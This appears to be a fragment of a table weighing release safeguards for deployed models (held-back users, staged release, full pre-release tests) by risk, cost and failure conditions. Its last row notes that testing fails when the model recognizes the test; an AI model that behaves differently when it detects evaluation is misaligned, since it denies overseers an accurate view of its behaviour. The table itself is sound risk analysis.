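| Held-back users | Runaway growth, if training includes their data | Older service for some people, and predictions that fit neither group | Users in different groups affect one another |
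| Staged release | Overshooting and the reach of a faulty version | A slower release | The effect appears only when most people use the model |
| Full tests before release | Harmful changes that training would reinforce | Delay | Adversaries adapt quickly, the behaviour is rare, or the model recognizes the test |
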